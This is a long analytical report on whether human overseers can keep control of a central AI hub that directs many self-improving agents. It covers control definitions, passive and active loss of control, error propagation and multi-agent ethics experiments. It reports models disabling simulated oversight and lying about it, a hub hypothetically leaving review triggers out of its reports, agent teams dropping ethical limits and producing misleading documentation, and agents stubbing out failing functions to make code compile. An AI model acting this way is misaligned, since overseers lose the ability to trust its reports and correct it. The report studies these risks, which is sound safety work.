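# Can humans keep control of a central AI that coordinates many self-improving systems?

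## The arrangement in question and what "controllable" means

An organisation that runs many AI systems at once can put one of them in charge of the rest. People give this central system instructions, and it divides the work among the others and reports back on what they have done. In this report, the *hub* is the central system, and a *worker* is any system that takes tasks from it. The *swarm* is all the workers and any links among them that bypass the hub. The *overseers* are the people with the right to direct, inspect, correct and stop the hub and the swarm.

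This is a familiar kind of management until the workers begin to improve themselves. Self-improvement means a system changes its own code, tools, training or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or those of its successors, to perform better. In a swarm, these changes can spread from one worker to another and up to the hub. The overseers then direct a system that differs from the one they started and may eventually surpass them at the work they have to judge.

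Suppose an AI laboratory puts five people in charge of a central AI, the hub, and the three thousand research agents it coordinates. One Monday the overseers tell the hub to make the next model a fifth cheaper to train without weakening its safety tests. The hub turns this into several hundred tasks. Some agents rewrite the training code, some run experiments, and some review the others' work. One agent finds that the hub queues experiments in an order that wastes computing time, and writes a patch to the hub's scheduling code. The reviewing agents approve the patch, the hub installs it, and the next day's work goes faster. Every evening the overseers receive a two-page report. By the end of the month the agents have replaced most of the code that ran on the first Monday, including the hub's, and they run on a model that did not exist when the overseers did their safety checks.

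### Four abilities that have to last

The five overseers might get everything they asked for and still not be in control, if they could have done nothing had the hub acted differently. So a definition of control has to concern what they are able to do. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, quote the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, which defines control as the ability to "exercise oversight over an AI system and adjust or ..." when it acts in unwanted ways. That covers inspecting, correcting and stopping. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add the ability to direct, because their definition starts with people's own aims. They consider people in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and set new ones when the old ones turn out badly.

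It is hard to decide how literally the hub should take directions. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders to the letter. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what people meant, and under delegated control, it acts without waiting for orders, based on its estimate of what people would approve. Explicit control fails even in theory for some orders, since no system can fully obey "Disobey me" (the simplest of several impossibility claims about control). It also fails in practice in the laboratory, because nobody can spell out the tasks of three thousand workers. The hub therefore has to work out for itself what would count as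 weakening a safety test. Uuk and colleagues write that the more room a system has to interpret its orders, the less its developers can predict and control it.

To inspect the system, the overseers need evidence of what the hub and the workers are doing, and the hub must not be able to secretly edit that evidence. The evening report is not enough, because the hub writes it. The overseers can then correct the system by reversing the scheduling patch, retraining a group of workers, or giving the hub a different goal. A system disposed to accept such changes, and to accept shutdown, is usually called *corrigible*. Shutdown has to stop every worker as well as the hub, and they have to stay stopped. A switch that halts only the hub leaves three thousand workers with unfinished tasks and possibly with ways to communicate with one another.

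Control depends on capacity as much as on access. Chin and colleagues take the requirement of "requisite variety" from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Under this requirement, whoever controls a process needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, including the ability to act often enough. Five people who can examine forty patches a day lack that capacity if the workers install four thousand.

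All four abilities must also survive the system's improvements, which sets the laboratory apart from any other large software project. The overseers built their tests, monitoring and stop switch for the system as it was on the first Monday. If the scheduling patch also happens to change what the hub records, the monitoring may keep producing reassuring output about a process that no longer exists, even if nobody intended to mislead the overseers. "Controllable", in the full sense, is therefore a claim about versions nobody has seen yet, and a clean test of today's version supports that claim only to the extent that what was tested carries over to later ones.

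Control in this sense is different from alignment. A system is aligned with its developers if it pursues what they intend. Uuk and colleagues treat alignment as sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong safeguards might keep control of a system whose goals differ from its developers'. For the laboratory, it seems at least as important that overseers who rely on alignment alone have nothing to fall back on if it is imperfect.

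Control also comes in degrees, and it always belongs to particular people. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one, and that one group may have it while another has lost it. For example, a laboratory might control its hub while the public does not. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control by how many people they harm and how hard they are to interrupt. A *deviation* is easy to contain. A *bounded* loss does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and a *strict* loss is permanent, with human extinction as their example. They also found that official definitions disagree about whether loss of control has to be irreversible. For the laboratory, a temporary loss still counts, because the hub is out of control for as long as nobody can halt it, even if that is only a week.

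### Active and passive loss

The overseers can lose these abilities in two ways. In *active* loss of control, the system works against them. In *passive* loss of control, people stop being able to supervise the system, or stop trying, even though it isn't working against them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both as loss of control.

Active loss could begin with small omissions. If training has rewarded the hub for finishing tasks quickly, and human review causes delays, the hub may come to leave the facts that trigger reviews out of its evening report. It would then be acting against its overseers, whether or not it could be said to intend this. For a severe case, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three conditions: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way,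 and people have deployed it where it has or can gain the opportunity to do so. The same report describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. It also says that experts disagree widely on how likely the severe scenarios are, and it judged that capabilities at the time were too weak to cause them.

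Uuk and colleagues assessed the experimental evidence more strictly. They rated 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, on whether each study measured what it set out to measure and whether its results would hold outside the test. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. The studies cover models up to mid-2025, so they provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into teams without being prompted to do so.

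Researchers have studied passive loss much less, as *International AI Safety Report* (2025) already noted. Overman and Bayati, drawing on that report, give two sources of it: people come to trust the system more than is warranted, or its decisions become too complex or too numerous to oversee. In the laboratory, the overseers might read every patch in the first week, a sample in the second, and only the hub's summary by the fourth, without breaking any rule. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reported that a swarm built by the coding company Cursor reached 1,000 commits (saved changes to code) per second. A person spending one minute on each commit would need almost seventeen hours to read one second's output.

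Dependence makes passive loss of control harder to undo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an economy in which each gain in efficiency deepens reliance on AI, until switching the systems off would take away people's livelihoods. The same dependence would affect the laboratory on a small scale. After a year, the off switch would still work, but nobody would press it because doing so would halt all research.

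Overman and Bayati formally answer part of this question. In their model, an agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can override the agent only when it has asked. They prove that, under certain conditions on both players' incentives, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot leave the human worse off. Designers may therefore be able to save human attention without giving up safety. But the model adds this choice to an underlying agent that never changes, while the agents in the laboratory change all the time.

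The two kinds of loss can also make each other worse. For example, overseers who have stopped reading the logs will not notice when a hub starts to leave things out.

### From Good's oracle to the AI Nanny

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) came close to describing the hub. He expected intelligent machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine, presumably organised as a hierarchy. He thought there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He did not say how the United Nations would exercise that control. He also foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

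In a well-known argument from 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would then never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an essay published by Gizmodo, writers who quote the passage tend to leave out this condition. The condition matters because people would be relying on the machine itself to tell them how to control it.

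In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one, and it might contain a great variety of independent agents. The laboratory's hub is also a single decision-maker coordinating many systems, but it is not a singleton because five people have authority over it. If it could prevent them from replacing it, it would no longer be a hub in the sense meant here.

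In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building a machine for roughly the singleton's role. It would be moderately smarter than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and would prevent dangerous technologies, including rival AI, while humanity worked out how to create something greater safely. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing what a strong majority of humans would oppose, and a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The essay rejected very long restraints on technology, but Goertzel's 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that restrains technology permanently.

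Goertzel conceded that people cannot specify such goals precisely. He proposed another goal, that the nanny be open-minded towards humans who think it has misinterpreted the others, but admitted that it could misinterpret that one too. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. The objection has force because nearly all of Goertzel's safeguards are dispositions of the AI itself, and his list doesn't require it to accept shutdown. He did see the danger in self-improvement and ruled out the fast kind. The laboratory drops that restriction but keeps the nanny's central position.

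### One place to instruct, one place to fail

Overseers have practical reasons to want a hub. They can instruct every worker at once, keep one set of records, and halt the work from one place. Organisation also improves results. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 23 hard mathematics problems under different arrangements. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that worked in organised phases solved 78%. The set is small, but the gap is wide enough to explain why laboratories care who directs whom. Bostrom makes a similar case on a larger scale for the singleton, which could end arms races that separate powers cannot end by themselves.

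Critics start from the same fact. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a single point of failure as a part whose failure disrupts the whole system, such as one AI system with a central role in the economy or in critical infrastructure. If the laboratory's hub misreads "do not weaken its safety tests", it passes the misreading to three thousand workers the same afternoon. Separate teams would probably have made different mistakes and caught some of each other's. Bostrom makes a similar point about politics, arguing that a badly run state loses people and ground to its neighbours and can copy better ones, whereas a bad singleton has no neighbours to compete with or copy. Eric Drexler's model of AI as many separate services has no central system, and neither does the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general ability emerges from many linked agents.

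Having a single place to inspect is useful only if the overseers can check the hub using information that does not pass through it. Otherwise, the hub alone could mislead them.

### What exists in late 2026

Software counterparts of the hub, which engineers call *orchestrators*, are in everyday use. An orchestrator is a model that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026) reports that agents at Meta became more reliable when the orchestrator had less to do. In Cursor's swarm, planner agents break a goal into smaller tasks and worker agents carry them out. The Decoder reports that every configuration of the swarm passed the whole test suite when rebuilding a database program from its manual.

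Large swarms also exist. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a swarm of 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them. According to Understanding AI, these agents create their own structures to suit the task. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had expected people to keep designing such organisations for some time, but in *The Dot and the Swarm*, published in One Useful Thing, he concedes that AI can learn to do this too.

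Existing systems lack the full self-improving loop. Cursor's agents record surprising findings in a "field guide" of fixed maximum length, which every new agent receives at the start. This is a weak form of self-improvement because later agents benefit from earlier agents' notes, but the models' weights stay frozen. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research under human direction. No laboratory is known to routinely run thousands of workers that retrain one another and rewrite the hub above them, so nobody has been able to test whether overseers keep their four abilities from one version of such a system to the next.

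## How a hub divides work, and what gets lost on the way down

Present-day orchestrators already turn one instruction into many, which is the first part of a hub's job. The overseers write to the hub, and the workers receive only what the hub writes to them. The overseers' ability to direct the workers therefore depends on which parts of their instruction the hub keeps when rewriting it.

### An orchestrator's cycle

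The cycle starts when the hub receives a goal and interprets it. The laboratory's target, a model that is a fifth cheaper to train, is a plain number. The condition about not weakening the safety tests is less clear. It could mean that the new model must pass the same tests with the same pass marks, or that the tests must stay as likely as before to catch a dangerous model. The rest of the cycle builds on whichever interpretation the hub adopts.

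Next, the hub decomposes the work, ideally into tasks that workers can do at the same time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from financial research in which one agent follows regulation and news, another reads the company's official filings, and a third assesses the effects on its operations. The laboratory's hub might likewise create separate tasks for loading data faster, finding a cheaper training schedule and cutting the running time of the test suite. These are sensible tasks, but the worker assigned the last one can complete it by deleting the slowest tests, and its instructions forbid this only if the hub has copied the overseers' condition into the task.

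To assign a task, the hub picks a worker and writes it a message containing the task, the tools it may use and whatever background the hub selects. While an agent working alone keeps the history of the job in one memory, a team has to condense that history into messages. Kim and colleagues treat the resulting loss of information as an unavoidable drawback of working in teams.

When the results come back, the hub checks them. Depending on what its designers allow, it can compare them, send a task back or overrule a worker. Kim and colleagues built centralised teams, each with three workers under one orchestrator, that could go through up to five rounds of this. Finally, the hub merges the accepted results into one answer, choosing what to leave out.

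### Who exchanges messages with whom

Not every team has a hub. In an *independent* layout, several agents work on the job without any contact, and a program joins their outputs together. In a *centralised* layout, every agent communicates only with the orchestrator. A *decentralised* team has no orchestrator, and its members debate until they agree. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and some direct links between workers. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two further arrangements: a hierarchy with several levels of coordinating agents, and a shared message pool that every agent can read and write to.

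The layout determines how much an overseer would have to watch. A purely centralised system with three thousand workers has three thousand links, all ending at the hub. If every worker could message every other, there would be about four and a half million links between workers.

Kim and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared these layouts using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each model alone and in the four team layouts on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so a team of three had to share roughly the amount of reasoning that a single agent could do alone.

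| Layout | Who exchanges messages | Average success | Reasoning turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins the outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every worker with every other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Each worker with the orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
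| Hybrid | Workers with the orchestrator and some peers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%, and centralised teams roughly halved it. The records of individual runs show why the centralised teams did worse in Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the messages between agents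 used up the budget.

Averaged over all benchmarks and team layouts, working in a team lowered performance by 0.3%. A hub that always divides its work would therefore be about as likely to hurt performance as to improve it. How well a hub does depends largely on whether it can recognise jobs that shouldn't be divided.

### What the error figures measure

The factor of 17.2 in the table's last column stands for the extra work that coordination failures cause in independent teams, not for seventeen times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues call it *trace-level* because they estimated it from the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote. Failure rates on whole tasks differ much less: 63% for independent teams, 53% for single agents and 54% for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues put the amplification of errors at the task level at about 1.1 to 1.3. When they controlled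 for other features of coordination, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success.

Better evidence for central checking comes from the kinds of error the teams made. Agents failed to use something the team had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised ones and 8.3% in centralised ones. An orchestrator that sees all the results can notice when one of them ignores another. But decentralised teams, whose agents debate as equals, achieved most of the same improvement, so the benefit seems to come mainly from having somebody check and only partly from having a hub do it. Hybrid teams had the most trouble with coordination, with misunderstood messages or conflicting tasks at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. Any swarm whose workers also communicate directly with each other could have the same problem.

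Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict success from the model's capability, the task and the measured features of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in held-out configurations (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), or 41% with a different measure of capability. This fit is modest, and the coordination features added little to it, since a much simpler equation using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full equation did better at ranking layouts, and correctly identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer models on a web-browsing benchmark, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid layout would be best.

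The experiments' most reliable finding is that teams add little once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If that threshold holds, dividing any given task will become less worthwhile as models improve. But the experiments divided a fixed amount of computing power, whereas laboratories that run thousands of agents usually use far more in total. The experiments were also small, with three workers in most teams and nine agents in the largest tests. The number of reasoning turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, and nobody knows whether that pattern holds for three thousand agents.

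In a smaller experiment on the web-browsing benchmark, Kim and colleagues built centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, for example 42% against 37% with Anthropic's models. The differences are small, and some may be due to chance. If they held up, a laboratory could keep its hub simple enough for the overseers to understand and use the capable models as workers. But a simple hub would probably be worse at spotting a capable worker's mistakes.

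### Twenty workers and one hub

Suppose the hub splits a job among 20 workers, and each independently gets its part wrong 5% of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so about 64% of runs contain at least one error.

Now suppose the hub checks every result and catches 80% of the errors. Each worker then leaves an undetected error 1% of the time. The share of runs with at least one undetected error falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, which is 18%.

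The hub can be wrong too. Give it a 5% chance of misreading the overseers' goal. A run now comes out right only if the hub has understood the goal and no worker's error has slipped through, which happens 0.95 × 0.82 = 78% of the time. The failure rate goes back up to 22%. In general, with *N* workers that each err with probability *e*, a hub that catches a fraction *c* of their errors and misreads the goal with probability *h*, the chance of a bad run is

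1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ᴺ

If the hub caught every worker error, *c* would be 1 and the formula would reduce to *h*. Five per cent of runs would still fail, and checking the workers more would not change that. In those runs the workers have done what the hub asked. Their results fit their tasks and fit together, and the hub checks them against the same misreading that produced the tasks. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the work with what the overseers wrote.

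These figures assume that workers err independently of one another, that the hub's chance of catching an error is the same however many there are, and that the hub's misreadings are unrelated to the workers' errors or to whether it catches them. Real swarms probably violate all three assumptions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, warns of "monoculture collapse", in which agents that run on similar models fail together on the same inputs. In the extreme case, all twenty workers make the same mistake in the same 5% of runs. The share of runs with an error then drops from 64% to 5%, but each of those runs contains twenty errors, so the average number of errors per run is still one.

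Shared errors are also harder to catch. If three workers each get a task wrong 5% of the time and the hub goes with the majority, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time when their errors are independent, but 5% of the time when they always err together. In the second case, the unanimous vote also makes the wrong answer look well supported. A hub that runs on the same model as its workers may have the same blind spot, and then its 80% catch rate would not apply to the errors they share. Reid and colleagues add that agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, which would make their agreement even less informative.

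With the laboratory's three thousand workers and the same error rates, about thirty undetected errors would get through in an average run. To bring the share of runs with an undetected error back down to 18%, the hub would have to catch 99.87% of all errors. Kim and colleagues found that teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer at best. These reductions aren't catch rates, but they suggest that even 80% is optimistic for the models tested. Overseers of a swarm this large would have to accept that every run contains mistakes and concentrate on those that could let a dangerous model through, such as a missing safety test, over those that cost money, such as a slow data loader.

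### One misreading, many workers

The 5% that checking cannot remove makes the hub a single point of failure. The hub can misread the goal. Even when it reads the goal correctly, it can lose a condition while splitting the goal up, accept a bad result because it matches the hub's expectations, or leave a worker's warning out of the combined answer. It can also be too slow, since every result has to wait for it, and if it goes down, the workers have no direction.

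Suppose the laboratory instead gave the same instruction to five separate hubs with six hundred workers each. If each hub misreads the goal 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misreads it rises to 23%, but the chance that all five do is about three in ten million. The laboratory would have more misunderstandings to deal with, but at least one hub would nearly always have understood the goal, and the disagreement between the hubs' plans would give the overseers something to investigate. Five copies of one model would provide much less protection, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

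A single hub is a single point of failure, but it also gives the overseers one place to fix mistakes. If they discover that the hub has misread "without weakening its safety tests", they can correct it once, and the correction can reach every worker the same day. With five hubs, they would have to correct each one that was wrong and then make sure the results still fitted together. The harm depends largely on how quickly somebody notices the misreading. If it is caught before the hub assigns any work, it does almost no harm, so it would make sense for the hub to send its interpretation to the overseers and wait for approval before assigning work.

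### When the goal survives and its limits do not

The errors described so far produce wrong results, which a test or a reviewer might catch. The limits in an instruction can also get lost while the work itself goes well. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this by giving the same jobs to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

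In each of the 12 tasks, business success conflicted with acceptable conduct. Ten asked an AI consultancy for a business proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company or individual, for instance over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed one another. The single agent received the same list of roles and instructions to simulate their discussion before answering. The other two tasks went to a software team. In one, agents built a system to recommend 50 news articles, using data in which false stories attracted more views. In the other, they wrote a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

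For the consultancy, several judge models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on "ethics", using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. Shen and colleagues claim only that the ethics score shows how closely behaviour follows the developer's specification. The software tasks needed no judge because the researchers could count the false articles recommended and the sepsis cases missed.

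On average, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a nearly perfect ethics score. With all refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 78% of the original.

Judge models might simply reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The judge models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so the gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still large. Only one person rated each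 proposal, and the raters were paid online workers without special training in ethics.

In one scenario, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentioned that its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority communities who kept refinancing their loans. A single agent refused to help target them and suggested transparent fees and financial education instead. A team of agents proposed finding postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and selling them products with 18-month refinancing cycles. Some agents on the team had raised ethical concerns, which the proposal turned into a plan for documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. The single agent's response scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business, while the team's scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

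Shen and colleagues read the records and found two mechanisms. First, dividing the work narrows what each agent considers. Agents with broad roles raised concerns about the proposals. Agents with narrow tasks, such as making financial projections or searching the web, did their part without considering the wider effects, and limits that nobody had written into their tasks tended to disappear. Agents working alone always had the entire request.

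In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, while another agent wrote ranking code that placed articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Of the 50 articles this team recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The team's articles drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. The reversed ranking looks at least as much like a programming mistake as a bad choice, and Shen and colleagues accept that failures of alignment can also come from failures of capability. Either way, overseers who read only the documentation would have thought the system was doing what they wanted.

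The second mechanism is that objections have no effect. When agents in the consultancy emailed ethical concerns, the others ignored them and then left those agents off later emails, so the agent writing the final proposal heard mostly from those that had carried on with the work. The software teams had formal reviews, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case an agent proposed an evaluation strategy that maximised misinformation, and the agent responsible for the ranking code approved it despite having designed a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues found that simple review-based remedies did not close the gap.

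Both mechanisms could easily operate in the laboratory. The worker that speeds up the test suite may never see the condition the overseers set. If another worker notices the missing tests and objects, its message goes to the hub, which may disregard it because it has a target to meet. Letting workers send objections straight to the overseers would help, provided the hub could not block the messages and the overseers had time to read them.

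### Does the hub itself cause the problem?

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat and random structures. The gap did not depend strongly on the structure, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke teams scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The agents' instructions mattered more, and ethics scores rose with the share of agents not told to ignore ethics. Including agents with harmful instructions makes this a noisy test of structure alone, but it gives no reason to think that removing the hub would have solved the problem. The damage seems to come from dividing the work, which every kind of team does.

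Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that its developer had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the gap stayed at 0.142 because single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21. In the software tasks, however, ethics scores with Opus 4.5 still fell as teams grew from one agent to eight.

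OpenAI's models did not show the same pattern. With GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both had low ethics scores. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams worked badly regardless of their ethics. When the researchers graded these models against criteria based on OpenAI's own published specification, they found differences in only some scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4, however, had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's.

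The hopeful interpretation is that the gap is specific to one generation of models, and training agents to keep the wider purpose in mind can remove it. The consultancy results with Opus 4.5 support this. But the news task shows that developers cannot tell from tests on single agents whether the gap will close, because the single agents improved there too. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better or worse. Overseers would have to test the whole swarm together, and repeat the tests whenever the models changed.

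### Williamson's layers

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson assumed that some of what a superior intends is lost each time it passes down a level. If a fraction *a* survives each step, *a*ⁿ remains after *n* steps. When *a* is 0.9, only 53% of the original intent is left after six steps. Williamson used this to explain why firms cannot grow indefinitely. More workers require more layers of management, so more of the original intent is lost.

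A hub seems to preserve more of the overseers' intent by reducing the number of steps between them and the workers. Human managers can direct only a limited number of people. If each directs seven, instructions take five steps to get from one head to three thousand workers, plus one step from the overseers to the head. A hub that directs all three thousand workers itself needs only two steps, from the overseers to the hub and from the hub to the workers. If 90% of the intent survives each step (*a* = 0.9), 81% reaches the workers through the hub, compared with 53% through the human managers.

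A hub can also attach the overseers' exact words to every task with almost no extra effort, which is hard to do in a large firm. A worker told to speed up the test suite would then also see the condition about not weakening it, though the worker might still give that condition too little weight.

The advantage holds only if *a* stays the same when one manager has three thousand subordinates. It probably doesn't, because a hub writing that many instructions can give less thought to each. If the wider span reduced *a* from 0.9 to 0.73, the flat arrangement would preserve no more than the tall one. The hub also has to read the reports coming back, which at 500 words each come to one and a half million words per round. A designer who finds this too much for one model will add agents in the middle to plan and summarise, which brings back the layers. Cursor's coding swarm, which has planner agents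 between the goal and the workers, already has some of this structure.

Williamson's formula leaves out repair. If the sender checks the work at each step and recovers 80% of what would have been lost, *a* rises from 0.9 to 0.98, and 89% of the intent survives even after six steps. In the laboratory, the hub can check the workers this way, but it cannot check the first step, because it may itself have misunderstood the overseers. If nobody checks that step, a flat hub preserves 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%, of the intent. Ten of the twelve percentage points lost are then lost between the overseers and the hub, so better checking further down could recover at most about two.

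The experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest a deeper problem with using a single *a*. Their teams pursued the business goal more effectively than single agents did, but lost the limits on how to pursue it. Separate survival rates for the goal and its limits would fit these results better. If 98% of the goal but only 80% of the limits survive each step, then 94% of the goal and 51% of the limits remain after three steps. The overseers would see costs falling as they had asked, but could not tell from those figures that about half of their limits had been lost.

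Nobody has yet measured these two rates in a large swarm, but overseers could estimate the second fairly easily. They could add a harmless condition to an instruction, such as a rule for naming files, and then count how many of the hub's messages to the workers still mention it, using a random sample taken directly from the message records.

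## What overseers can see through the hub

More information is lost on the way up from the workers than on the way down to them. The laboratory's hub condenses one and a half million words of workers' reports into two pages for the overseers. Reading all the reports would take one person a hundred hours at 250 words a minute. The overseers therefore need a summary, and what they know about the swarm depends on what the hub includes in that summary.

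### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to run several robots at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", which is how long it can work without attention. They also used a measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to two quantities that can be timed:

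fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps working usefully on one round of instructions, and interaction time is how long the person spends on that round. Suppose an AI agent needs two minutes of interaction time in every hour. One person can then handle 30 agents, and 30,000 agents need 1,000 people on duty at any moment. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, an employer whose staff work 40 hours would have to hire 4,200 people. The laboratory's five overseers could handle 150 agents at this rate, but with 3,000 they have six seconds an hour for each.

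Even 30 agents per person is too many, because several agents can need help at once. If requests arrive at random and take two minutes each on average to handle, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 8 minutes with 24 agents and 28 minutes with 28 agents. With 30, the queue keeps growing. An agent that keeps working while it waits is unsupervised. Operators also misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone, which is one reason fan-out estimates tend to be too high. Real robot teams have ranged from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

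The formula has a bigger weakness as a measure of control. It depends on how much attention an agent needs to keep working, so an agent that never asks for anything has infinite fan-out, whatever it is doing. A hub raises fan-out by answering the workers' questions so that no person has to. To measure control, interaction time would have to mean the time a person needs to find out whether an agent's work is acceptable, which doesn't shrink just because the agent has stopped asking questions.

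### One engineer and sixty-four agents

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the engineer who created Bun, did something close to the overseers' job on a small scale. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release Anthropic model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

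The port added just over a million lines. At one line a second for eight hours a day, Sumner would have needed 35 days to read them. Instead he read parts of the new code beside the old, checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and watched the output of the workflows. When something went wrong, he had the workflow's instructions changed and left the agents to fix the code. At one point the agents were told to make the code compile, which means passing the checks needed to turn it into a program that can run. They did this partly by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. An overseer who saw only the falling number of errors would have taken this for progress.

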